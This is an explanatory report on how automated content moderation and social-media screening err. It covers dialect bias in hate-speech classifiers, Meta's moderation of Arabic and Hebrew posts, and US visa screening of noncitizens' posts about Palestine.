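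The much-quoted 46% figure is probably based on a few dozen tweets. Another team rebuilt the test and found only 49 tweets in African American English without a toxic label. Its version of the classifier wrongly flagged 38% of them.

That shortage of harmless examples helps to explain the bias. The searches for slurs that Garg and colleagues described bring in many tweets by people who use those words harmlessly. Annotators see only the text and judge it by their own sense of what is rude. In the first dataset, 97% of the test tweets in African American English had a toxic label. A model trained on such data can predict the label quite well from the dialect alone, so it learns to do this and flags even tweets that the annotators had not labelled toxic. The false positive rates above count only these errors. If an annotator wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive, the model's flag counts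 as correct.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues then tried to change the annotators' judgement. For each of 1,351 tweets, they collected five ratings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One group of workers saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race.

Workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings in the first condition, 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they considered race. In the latter two conditions, they were also less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally, but this change was statistically significant only in the race condition.

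The experiment tested annotators, but it is also some of the best evidence on what human reviewers need. A reviewer who sees a flagged post without its context is in much the same position as the annotators whose labels trained the classifier, and will probably repeat many of their mistakes. Adding a single line about dialect reduced "offensive" ratings by roughly a fifth. The lower ratings are not necessarily correct, and Sap and colleagues caution that some workers may have just wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced and that three-quarters of the workers were white.

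Annotators' own views also matter, though perhaps not much. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09.

### When the answer depends on the speaker

Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) inserted different LGBTQ+ slurs into 109 tweets by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged each version twice, once as if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once as if the author did not. They called 15.5% of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the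 second.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, caught 97% of the harmful posts by group members, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful, which implies that it flagged roughly 80% of the harmless ones. When it was given a note about each post's author and four worked examples, it flagged just under 40% of the harmless posts. For Meta's LLaMA 2, the same additions cut the rate from about 70% to just over 20%, though the note alone hardly helped. The Mechanical Turk workers needed only a reminder, presumably because they already knew something about how Black Americans talk.

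These results exaggerate how often the models fail in general, since Dorn and colleagues picked tweets that another classifier scored as highly toxic. But earlier systems also failed on reclaimed slurs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2021 test in which four models, two of them commercial, correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of such posts as non-hateful. The same models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs.

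### Attempts to remove the bias

One repair is to train the classifier to ignore dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used three connected parts. An encoder turns each tweet into numbers, a classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the tweet is toxic, and an adversary uses them to guess the dialect. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the other two parts to minimise

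α × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 0.5)

A prediction of 0.5 means the adversary cannot identify the dialect. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which put most of the weight on hiding the dialect from the adversary.

On the larger of Sap and colleagues' two datasets, this reduced the share of harmless tweets in African American English that the model called abusive from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On the smaller one, the false positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues attribute this rise to the test set, which had only 49 harmless tweets. But the rate also rose slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%, on 20,000 separate tweets in the dialect. A better explanation may be that when 97% of the tweets in a dialect are labeled toxic, the model has too few harmless examples to learn the difference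 between the dialect and abuse.

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried other methods, some of which trained the model alongside a second one that learned the obvious cues, while others discarded training examples that were too easy. The best method cut the false positive rate on tweets in African American English from 16.8% to 13.7%. Among tweets by people who had stated their own race, the original model flagged 12.6% of those by Black authors and 7.2% of those by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. After debiasing, the model flagged both groups less often, but the ratio rose to 1.84 because the rate fell proportionally more for white authors.

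Correcting the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite African American English tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, and removed the label if a classifier considered the new version harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The false positive rate fell to 12.7%, and the ratio between Black and white authors fell to 1.53. They warned against real-world use, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English in training.

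A later test of identity words by Jin and colleagues supported that warning. It included a model from this project, which was the most biased of all those tested. Mentioning Black people raised its hate score by 33.9 percentage points relative to the typical group. Correcting dialect bias evidently may not reduce other biases, so a product described as "debiased" needs testing for each of them.

Jin and colleagues also tried subtracting each group's average bias from the score. With Perspective, this raised the share of hateful posts caught from 55% to 75% for disabled people and from 62% to 78% for women, with little loss of precision. The subtraction hardly affected the newer Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1.

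Adjusting scores by dialect carries another risk because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, a system made less sensitive to a dialect also gives less protection to people who speak it. Anyone who reports a lower false positive rate for a group should therefore also report the missed abuse.

### Language models as moderators

Larger language models have reduced some of these errors. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 was less influenced by identity words than the 1-billion-parameter version. It also correctly passed 94% of harmless posts expressing negative emotions, compared with 32% for HateBERT.

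Dialect bias persists. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models from nine organisations rated texts in African American English and standard English. Eighteen rated the African American English texts as more toxic, and all 19 rated them as less professional in tone. The average difference was only 0.09 points for toxicity, compared with 0.77 for professional tone. These averages don't show how many harmless posts would cross a moderation threshold, but a small shift could matter for posts near it.

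Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, from a keyword list to two current language-model moderators. They compared each system's ability to separate harmful posts from harmless lookalikes with that of an individual native speaker. The systems fell short in 51 of the 55 combinations. The more capable ones did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so progress widened the gap between languages. A language that a system reads badly can even look well treated if the test reports only false positives, because a system that recognises little in that language may also flag little. (Two of the three authors work for a company, Tuteliq, but the test leaves out commercial services.)

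### Measuring bias means guessing who people are

Almost all the dialect figures above depend on a second model. Twitter does not record its users' race, so Davidson, Sap, Xia and their colleagues all used a tool that had learned which words are typical of tweets from Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. Some of the words that lead this tool to classify a tweet as African American English may also lead a hate-speech classifier to flag it, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap.

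The tool's dialect estimate for a tweet also correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the author identified as African American. When Sap and colleagues used authors' stated race instead of inferred dialect, the classifiers were still more likely to call Black authors' tweets offensive, but by a factor of about 1.5 rather than more than two.

Guessing users' identities more accurately would improve bias audits, but it would also make it easier to single people out. A platform that estimates every user's race to compare false positive rates has created a list of its probable Black users, which a government could demand or an employee could misuse. Similarly, a moderation system that records which users are gay or transgender will wrongly remove fewer of their posts containing reclaimed slurs, but in a country that prosecutes gay people, that record is far more dangerous than the removals.

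Testing a classifier by swapping "gay" for "straight" in a sentence requires no information about users, but it can only reveal bias about the people a post mentions. To study bias against the people who write posts, researchers can ask volunteers for information about themselves. The tweets with stated race came from 4,132 survey participants who had shared both their race and their Twitter name. Only 374 of them were African American, so a panel like this would need to be much larger to measure differences within that group, such as between Black women and Black men.

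## Arabic and Hebrew posts on Facebook and Instagram

Dialect causes similar problems on a much larger scale in Arabic. In a 2020 internal study, Facebook staff described Arabic as a family of languages, many of them "mutually incomprehensible". Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the study in 2021 along with other internal documents.

### What the 77% figure measured

Another of the leaked documents, from December 2020, reviewed moderation across the Middle East and North Africa. According to WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, the document reported that the algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. A Facebook spokesperson told the magazine that the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance. An Associated Press story on the same leak, *Facebook's language gaps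 weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021), attributes the 77% to human moderators instead.

The 77% figure is almost certainly the share of flagged posts that were acceptable, which would make the precision 23%. If it were the false positive rate, the system would have flagged about three-quarters of all harmless Arabic posts, making Facebook nearly unusable for Arabic speakers. Very few posts promote terrorism, so flagging posts by coin flip would be far less precise, and WIRED's description of the result as "worse than a coin flip" is misleading. WIRED doesn't report how many posts Facebook's staff checked or how they chose them.

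Flagged posts often went to people who could not read them. If they had gone only to people who could, a precision of 23% might have been tolerable. Locally recruited staff in Casablanca did most of the Arabic review, and one document warned that errors on posts from outside North Africa were "virtually guaranteed". Reviewers also misjudged posts from within the region. In 2020 Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service, lost the ability to livestream because of a 2017 post in Egyptian Arabic that criticised a conservative cleric. Algorithms had flagged the post as promoting terrorism, and human reviewers agreed. An internal investigation found that staff who reviewed a set of El Sokkari's posts had wrongly acted against them 90% of the time. Facebook later restored the posts.

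Facebook had also been wrong to disable nearly half of the advertising accounts in the region whose owners appealed.

### BSR's review of May 2021

In September 2021 the Oversight Board asked for an independent study of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. The company, which renamed itself Meta that October, commissioned the study from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a business network and consultancy. BSR examined moderation during May 2021, when protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into riots, Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza.

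BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected people, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed Meta's internal data on decisions in both languages. The review, published in September 2022, gives the direction of the errors but no error rates, because BSR judged the data too weak for formal disclosure. BSR also could not say how much Meta should have removed, since nobody had measured how much content in Israel or Palestine broke the rules.

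Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user, and left up more Hebrew content that broke the rules. An Arabic speaker could have a harmless post removed while a threat against them in Hebrew stayed online. BSR traced much of this to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Without a Hebrew classifier, Meta was less likely to flag a Hebrew post wrongly, but also less likely to catch incitement. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

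BSR also found that Meta had wrongly restricted Israeli accounts and had missed praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis. Some of the per-user gap might reflect different rates of rule-breaking in the two languages, but there was no data on those rates.

BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifier was probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, partly because the dialect is less common and partly because the training labels came from reviewers who misunderstood it. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect, which BSR listed as a possible cause for Meta to investigate. If so, misunderstandings of the dialect could affect both the classifier's training and the review of posts. Hebrew posts were easier to review because most Hebrew speakers live in one country and the language is more standardised.

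Facebook and Instagram had too few reviewers in both Arabic and Hebrew for a workload that rose as much as tenfold on peak days. Wrongful removals also led to strikes that made users' posts or accounts harder to find, and the strikes stayed in place unless the user appealed.

One of the worst errors did not involve a classifier. A worker at an outsourcing company added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after copying terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The block hid a hashtag that people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, days after Israeli police had entered the mosque.

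BSR found no sign that Meta intended to harm any group. It called the result "unintentional bias", meaning that neutral-looking policies and processes affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. Meta published the review but stated that this did not mean it accepted the findings or methods.

A later academic study, *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025), examined 448 deleted Arabic posts about the 2021 conflict. More than half should have stayed up, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules*. Like the 77%, this figure is a share of the posts Facebook acted against, not of all harmless Arabic posts.

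### A lower threshold for Palestinians

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta normally required its filter to be 80% certain that a comment broke the rules before acting on it. Meta lowered this threshold to 40% for much of the region, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. That investigation, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), quotes an employee's objection on an internal forum for Muslim staff: "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment". Meta replied that more comments from the Palestinian territories were breaking its rules.

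A made-up example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose the scores are accurate, so that 40% of the comments scored at 40% break the rules. Of 10,000 comments, 200 score above 80% (average 90%), 500 score between 40% and 80% (average 60%) and 1,000 score between 25% and 40% (average 32.5%).

| Threshold | Comments suppressed | Break the rules | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 180 | 20 |
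| 40% | 700 | 480 | 220 |
| 25% | 1,700 | 805 | 895 |

Lowering the threshold from 40% to 25% blocks another 325 harmful comments and 675 acceptable ones. If Israelis and Palestinians each wrote these same 10,000 comments, Palestinians would lose about four times as many acceptable comments as Israelis, even though the filter was equally accurate for both.

A threshold of t implies that wrongly suppressing a comment is t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as missing a harmful one. That ratio is four at 80%, two-thirds at 40% and one-third at 25%. Meta's thresholds of 40% for Tel Aviv and 25% for Ramallah therefore treated wrongly suppressing a comment from Ramallah as half as bad as wrongly suppressing one from Tel Aviv.

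Meta could defend this if missed comments from the Palestinian territories were more dangerous, or if the filter scored real threats in Palestinian Arabic too low. The reason it gave is weaker, because where rule-breaking is more common, an accurate filter already gives more comments high scores and suppresses more of them at the same threshold. BSR's finding also gave Meta grounds to trust the scores less for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects.

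By this time Meta had Hebrew classifiers, but internal documents acknowledged their shortcomings, according to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group. Its director, Nadim Nashif, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the company was "doing something" but that it was "not very effective".

Automated removal also hurt people trying to document attacks on Israelis. Meta's automated system removed a video of a woman begging Hamas-led kidnappers not to kill her, even though the caption urged people to watch it to understand the horror of October 7. In a December 2023 ruling, the Oversight Board found that the lower thresholds had "increased the likelihood of mistakenly removing valuable, non-violating content", as quoted in Today in the Markets' *Meta faces accusations over content moderation in Israel-Hamas conflict*. Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary but had not restored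 the old ones by December 11, according to a Board decision in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Meta did withhold the usual strikes when it removed content for matching a bank of known videos.

### Human Rights Watch's 1,050 cases

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) is the best-known count of censorship cases from those weeks. In October 2023 the organisation publicly asked, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for evidence of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. Researchers read 1,285 reports, checked screenshots and context, and excluded any that were unverifiable, off topic or possible incitement. Of the remaining 1,050 cases, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

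That ratio doesn't measure how Meta treated the two sides, because people chose whether to report, and those who follow Human Rights Watch or heard about the call may well be more sympathetic to Palestinians. The researchers warn that the cases don't necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. They also had no count of the pro-Palestinian posts that Meta left alone, which they acknowledge were numerous.

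The cases are useful as evidence of how moderation failed. Most of the content was in English, so a poor Arabic classifier cannot explain most of the removals. Three users had an image removed under the rule against nudity, though it showed a fully clothed man holding a girl, both dead. Instagram removed a Turkish broadcaster's report of a statement by Gaza's health ministry, presumably because Hamas runs the ministry. But a user who reported the comment "Make Gaza a parking lot" was told that it broke no rule.

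In more than 300 cases, users showed that they could not appeal a restriction on their account, so these cases would not be counted in any overturn rate. Meta told Human Rights Watch that its teams were considering the context of hostage images and could make exceptions for newsworthy posts.

Complaints continued after 2023. In *The Platformicide of Palestine* (2026), Cristiano and 7amleh analysed 3,520 cases from 2021 to 2025. In almost 70% of them, according to Mondoweiss' *New report details Meta's crackdown on Palestinian digital content* (2026), Meta had not clearly told users which policy they had violated. Users submitted these cases too, so the sample has the same weakness.

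### The ban on calling listed people "shaheed"

Some of the removals followed Meta's rules. The company bans praise, or since December 2023 "glorification", of anyone on its secret list of dangerous organisations and individuals, which draws on US terrorism designations. It treated the Arabic honorific "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", as praise whenever it referred to someone on the list, even in news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, which are usually exempt.

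According to the Oversight Board's March 2024 opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, Meta believed that "shaheed" probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. People also use the word for victims of war, accidents and terrorism, and it can be a first name. The Board gives the example of a resident who complains about the state of a local road named after a listed person. Under the old rule, even a reviewer who knew the dialect perfectly would have had to remove the complaint.

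The Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after October 7, and only two supported Hamas. The sample left out posts Meta had already removed, so it probably understates how often the word accompanied praise. But Meta, which could see the removed posts, told the Board that it had noticed no change in how people used the word.

The Board advised Meta to remove such references only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. Even then, the Board said, the exceptions for news and discussion should apply. A minority disagreed. Some thought terrorist groups' use of the word to glorify killers was reason enough to keep the ban, while others wanted caution because nobody had good data on either the harm or the wrongful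 removals.

Meta had begun reconsidering the rule in 2020 but did not reach agreement. In July 2024, after testing the three signals on real posts, it accepted the Board's approach in full (Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024)). The Board's data team later found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5%, according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025). News events may explain some of the increase, and the figure excludes posts by ordinary users that few people see.

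Meta disclosed less about its classifiers. It had told the Board that a single "General Language – Arabic" classifier made the first check under this policy, and that it tested accuracy across the whole policy area. The Board replied that a classifier that is accurate on average could still do badly on posts containing "shaheed". Meta has since begun measuring accuracy for each type of violation, but it refuses to publish results by language or region, so outsiders cannot check whether the 77% figure still roughly holds.

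### Meta's promises in 2025 and 2026

BSR made 21 recommendations. In 2022 Meta agreed to carry out ten and part of another four, promised to study six, and declined to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should apply to platforms. In its final update (2025), Meta reported 16 as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. Meta already considered four of those 16 complete before it answered the review in 2022.

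In November 2024, Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends it to the moderators most likely to understand it, which directly addresses the failure in Casablanca. Meta expects fewer errors but has published no figures from before and after the change. It has since begun replacing human reviewers.

Meta dropped two other proposals, citing limited resources and other priorities. One would have told users exactly how a post broke the rules, which they need to know to write a good appeal. The other would have tracked how much hate speech targets each group. Without that data, Meta still cannot show whether it protects Jews, Muslims and Arabs equally well.

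The recommendation still in progress concerned governments that ask Meta to remove posts for breaking Meta's own rules, rather than through a court order. Human Rights Watch reports that Israel's Cyber Unit made 5,990 requests to platforms in 2021, about 90% of them to Facebook and Instagram, and that platforms complied with 82% overall. Meta's public figures for that year show only 291 restrictions under Israeli law. In March 2026, in an appendix to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), Meta declared its work on disclosing such requests complete. It cited its reports for the European Union and Turkey as evidence, but neither covers requests from Israel.

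In contrast to October 2023, Meta has since January 2025 required much more certainty before removing most content and has waited for user reports about less severe violations, according to its *Human rights report* (2026). That should reduce wrongful removals, but automated systems still search for terrorist content, the category in which the leaked document reported the Arabic errors. The report's only example of progress on languages and dialects that are hard to moderate is software that transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages but does not judge whether the words are harmful. Meta can also turn automatic searches for hate speech back on in countries in crisis, as it did in Libya.

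## The US government's screening of noncitizens' social media posts

Since early 2025 the US government has searched social media for reasons to cancel noncitizens' visas. A post about Palestine can now contribute to an arrest and deportation proceedings, whereas Meta's errors usually led to the loss of a post or an account. The news site Axios first described the State Department's programme, which the department calls "Catch and Revoke", on March 6, 2025. It reported that the programme included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts.

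Much of what the public knows about the screening comes from *AAUP v. Rubio*, a lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors against Secretary of State Marco Rubio. At the trial in July 2025, officials testified about how they had handled the first cases. Three unions have since brought a second suit, *UAW v. State Department*, and UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) draws heavily on that testimony. It also contains allegations, especially about software, that no court has tested.

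### From a list of names to an arrest

Two executive orders of January 2025 set the policy. One directs agencies to ensure that noncitizens in the country "do not bear hostile attitudes" toward its citizens, culture, government or founding principles. The other calls for using every available legal tool against antisemitic harassment and violence.

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), formed a "Tiger Team" of analysts to look into protesters. HSI leaders gave the team thousands of names. The analysts searched each person's social media and other public material, then wrote a "report of analysis". An ICE official testified that the information they collected could include phrases such as "Free Palestine".

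HSI forwarded some of the reports to the State Department, where staff sometimes did further searches. An official there could then revoke the person's visa. Rubio could also find that the person's presence might have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", which can make even a permanent resident deportable. After either decision, the State Department notified Homeland Security, which could send agents to arrest the person.

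In these early cases, the analysts started with names, and the unions cite no testimony that a classifier chose the people agents arrested. Software probably matters more in the wider screening that followed. NBC News reported in April 2025 that a Homeland Security task force was using data tools to search the social media histories of an estimated 1.5 million foreign students. In August, the State Department said all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting". It also tells applicants for student, exchange and some skilled-worker visas to make their profiles public. In a cable about visitors to Harvard, the department told officers to consider whether having a private account or no account suggested evasiveness.

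US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on green cards and citizenship, completed 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. Under a plan approved in February 2026, it expects to collect account names from about 3.5 million people a year, more than 270 times the number of checks it completed in 2025. Unless USCIS hires many more officers, software will have to choose which accounts they read.

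Errors would be hard to avoid at that scale. Suppose that one visa holder in 10,000 supports a terrorist group, and that software catches 90% of these supporters while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 555,000 of the 55 million, and fewer than one in 100 of those would be a supporter. (These rates are invented, since the government has published none.)

### What the officials checked

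Several people reviewed each of the best-known cases before an arrest, and some noticed problems. Rümeysa Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University, had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to student resolutions about Israel and Palestine. Stuart Wilson, a senior visa official, wrote in a memo that Homeland Security had provided no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or made public statements supporting terrorism. John Armstrong, the senior official in the consular bureau, revoked her visa anyway. Masked agents arrested Öztürk in the street on March 25, 2025.

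Wilson had found the kind of gap in the evidence that human review is supposed to catch. But Wilson could only advise, and Armstrong could revoke the visa without the missing evidence.

Armstrong had doubts about the case against Mohsen Mahdawi, a permanent resident and Columbia University student. He noted in a memo to Rubio that Homeland Security had found no sign of material support for terrorism, and warned that a court might connect Mahdawi's actions to protected speech. Rubio approved the deportation case, and agents arrested Mahdawi at an interview for US citizenship.

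A second department's review can add very little if it accepts the first department's answer to the central question, as in the case of Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University. HSI's report concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content." Secretary of State Marco Rubio decided that Khan Suri was deportable, relying on Homeland Security's assessment, "to which we defer".

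The agents who made the arrests were checking their legal authority to do so. Brian Cunningham, who supervised Öztürk's arrest, testified that he could not recall another visa revocation that had "come top-down like this", according to a Politico report quoted in Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025). Cunningham asked the agency's lawyers whether the arrest was on solid legal ground, which was a sensible check but did not reassess what Öztürk had written.

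Even officials who wanted to apply the policy consistently would have had trouble, because they apparently lacked the kind of written rule that content moderators can compare with a post. When asked at trial about guidance on what counts as antisemitism, Armstrong replied, "I cannot remember a concrete piece of guidance".

### Political speech and an altered map

In the same testimony, Armstrong discussed which statements could count as support for terrorism and so justify revoking a visa. They included the slogan "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free", denunciations of Zionism, calls for an arms embargo on Israel and descriptions of Israel as an "apartheid state". The slogan can express anything from a demand for equal rights to a wish to destroy Israel, and readers can't tell which from the words alone. A call for an arms embargo is an ordinary foreign policy position.

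The executive order on antisemitism has a similar problem, because it relies on a definition whose examples include calling the existence of a State of Israel "a racist endeavor". Kenneth Stern, the definition's lead drafter, has objected to its use against political speech.

USCIS went further in March 2026 with guidance on green cards. According to a New York Times report that UAW quotes, the training materials tell officers to treat a history of supporting "anti-American views" or antisemitic terrorism, ideologies or groups as "overwhelmingly negative". Their examples of posts that should count against an applicant include one showing a map of Israel with the country's name crossed out and replaced by "Palestine", and another that reads "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine".

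Software that reads text in images could find many copies of the map, but it would have much more trouble determining why someone posted it. The person may want Israel destroyed, may be making a point about history, or may be sharing the map to condemn it. An officer could ask the applicant, but the training materials already specify how to weigh such a post.

The slogan in the second example condemns terror, so a competent classifier for support of terrorism might well not flag it. Under the guidance that would be a miss, and making the classifier more accurate by that standard would mean training it to flag the protest. Since the decision is discretionary, an officer can also count the post against an applicant without finding that the applicant broke any law.

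### What the software is reported to do

Procurement records show that both departments have bought tools for searching social media. The unions' descriptions of these tools rely mainly on the sellers' publicity. ONYX, made by Fivecast, reportedly tracks "shifts in sentiment and emotion" in a person's posts. It also looks for keywords, objects and text in images to identify the level of "risk" associated with that person. Babel X, made by Babel Street, searches posts for "potential threats" and can monitor for new material about someone. Tangles, which ICE buys from Penlink, can analyse the sentiment of a target's posts, try to identify faces and put accounts on a watch list.

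None of this publicity includes error rates for political speech. Sentiment analysis estimates how positive or negative a text is, which is weak evidence of what its writer supports. Someone grieving over a bombed hospital and someone cheering an attack may both write angrily. A "threat" or "risk" label is even less certain because it requires inferring what a person intends to do from their words.

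No one has established that any of these scores led to a visa revocation, or that the government reused a content-moderation classifier. ONYX, Babel X and Tangles are investigation tools that their makers sell for finding and watching people. UAW alleges only that the government uses "these or other similar" technologies. Homeland Security lists Babel X among its deployed AI tools but has no publicly listed active contract for it.

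In its account of Palantir, a data-analysis company, Amnesty inferred too much from such records. ICE ordered a system called ImmigrationOS from Palantir in April 2025, under a contract that Amnesty put at $30 million. In July, Amnesty wrote to the company that the system could monitor posts and analyse sentiment, and that these capabilities matched those of Catch and Revoke. But the ICE requirements that Amnesty quoted concern choosing whom to arrest, tracking people who leave the country and managing deportations, and don't mention social media.

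Palantir replied that it was "not providing the operating system" for the programme and that its work for ICE did not enable the monitoring of student activists. In August Amnesty International told the company that it had removed its references to ImmigrationOS searching public sources. Amnesty kept the narrower argument that products that help ICE with enforcement are implicated because ICE carries out arrests under Catch and Revoke. This argument may be right, but it concerns what happens after someone has judged the posts. Babel Street did not respond to Amnesty's questions.

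### The government's defence and the courts' findings

The government presents the screening as a matter of security. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the department vets applicants to make sure they will obey US law and won't endanger the public or the country's security and interests (Lewis, 2026, *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*). The spokesperson also said officers use "a variety of methods" to make informed decisions, so the department's position is that people make the decisions. In March 2025 Rubio spoke of student visa holders who vandalise universities, harass other students and take over buildings.

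The defence has some basis in immigration law, which has long allowed officials to refuse entry to people who endorse terrorist activity. An officer who finds a post praising a massacre therefore has good reason to act on it. The defence is much harder to apply to Öztürk. A Homeland Security spokesperson said that investigators had found activities "in support of Hamas", but Wilson's memo had recorded no evidence of public support for any terrorist organisation. Rubio refused to explain how the government identifies people, saying that it was looking for more of them. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot measure how often the screening is wrong.

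On September 30, 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled against the government in *AAUP v. Rubio*. The judge found that Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had deliberately singled out a few people for speaking out, with the goal of "tamping down pro-Palestinian student protests" and frightening others with similar views into silence. If that finding stands, more accurate screening would not have protected these people, because officials chose them for what they had actually said. The case is now before the First Circuit appeals court, where the government filed a brief on October 29, 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Government's Response and Reply* (2026).

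A second federal judge, Noël Wise, reached a similar result in August 2026, holding that the policies of deporting foreign students for their speech were unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

Individual cases have had mixed results. Immigration judges ended the proceedings against Öztürk and Mahdawi after Homeland Security failed to prove that they were deportable. Agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident and former Columbia student, in March 2025. In January 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, dismissed his challenge to his detention as premature.

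The unions' case is at an earlier stage. On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein denied the government's motion to dismiss it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. He ruled that the unions had standing to sue and that the court had jurisdiction, but did not decide whether the surveillance is lawful or whether the allegations about AI are true. He gave the government until October 16 to answer the allegations.

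### Union members who changed what they post

Few noncitizens have been treated as Öztürk and Khalil were, but many more may have censored themselves to avoid it. In *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia (2026) argues that the programme forces noncitizens to choose between speaking freely and protecting their immigration status. Femia is a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents the unions.

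To support that claim, the United Automobile Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) surveyed their own members. The UAW also represents about 120,000 university workers, many of them graduate students. The unions first described "Viewpoint-Driven Monitoring of Non-Citizens' Social Media" and asked members whether they already knew about it. The survey ended there for those who did not, and the unions asked the rest whether they had changed their social media activity as a result.

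| Union | Knew of the monitoring | Changed their activity | Noncitizens who changed | Everyone else who changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 (84%) | 254 of 513 (50%) |
| CWA | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 37 of 117 (32%) |
| AFT | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 (80%) | 289 of 954 (30%) |

These percentages don't describe union members in general, let alone noncitizens in the United States. More than 1,000 of the UAW's nearly one million active and retired members responded, and those worried about the monitoring were probably more likely to do so. The survey also described the monitoring as "viewpoint-driven", which is one of the points in dispute. The percentages are also higher because they exclude people who hadn't heard of the monitoring. Among AFT respondents, 33% of those who already knew about it had changed their behavior, compared with 20% of all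 1,655.

The difference between noncitizens and everyone else is more informative, since both groups answered the same questions. Fear about immigration status would be expected to produce such a difference, and 211 of the 217 UAW noncitizens who changed their activity cited fear for their own status as a reason. But frightened noncitizens may have been especially keen to answer, so the true difference could be smaller.

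Among the UAW respondents, 384 had held back from posting at least once and 122 had deleted whole accounts. The subject they most commonly avoided was criticism of the Trump administration, ahead of Israel and Palestine, although the best-known arrests had concerned Palestine. One CWA member, a teacher and permanent resident, deleted an X account because it held too many old posts to check, and also dropped Palestine from the usual curriculum. Another union member decided not to report stolen wages, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

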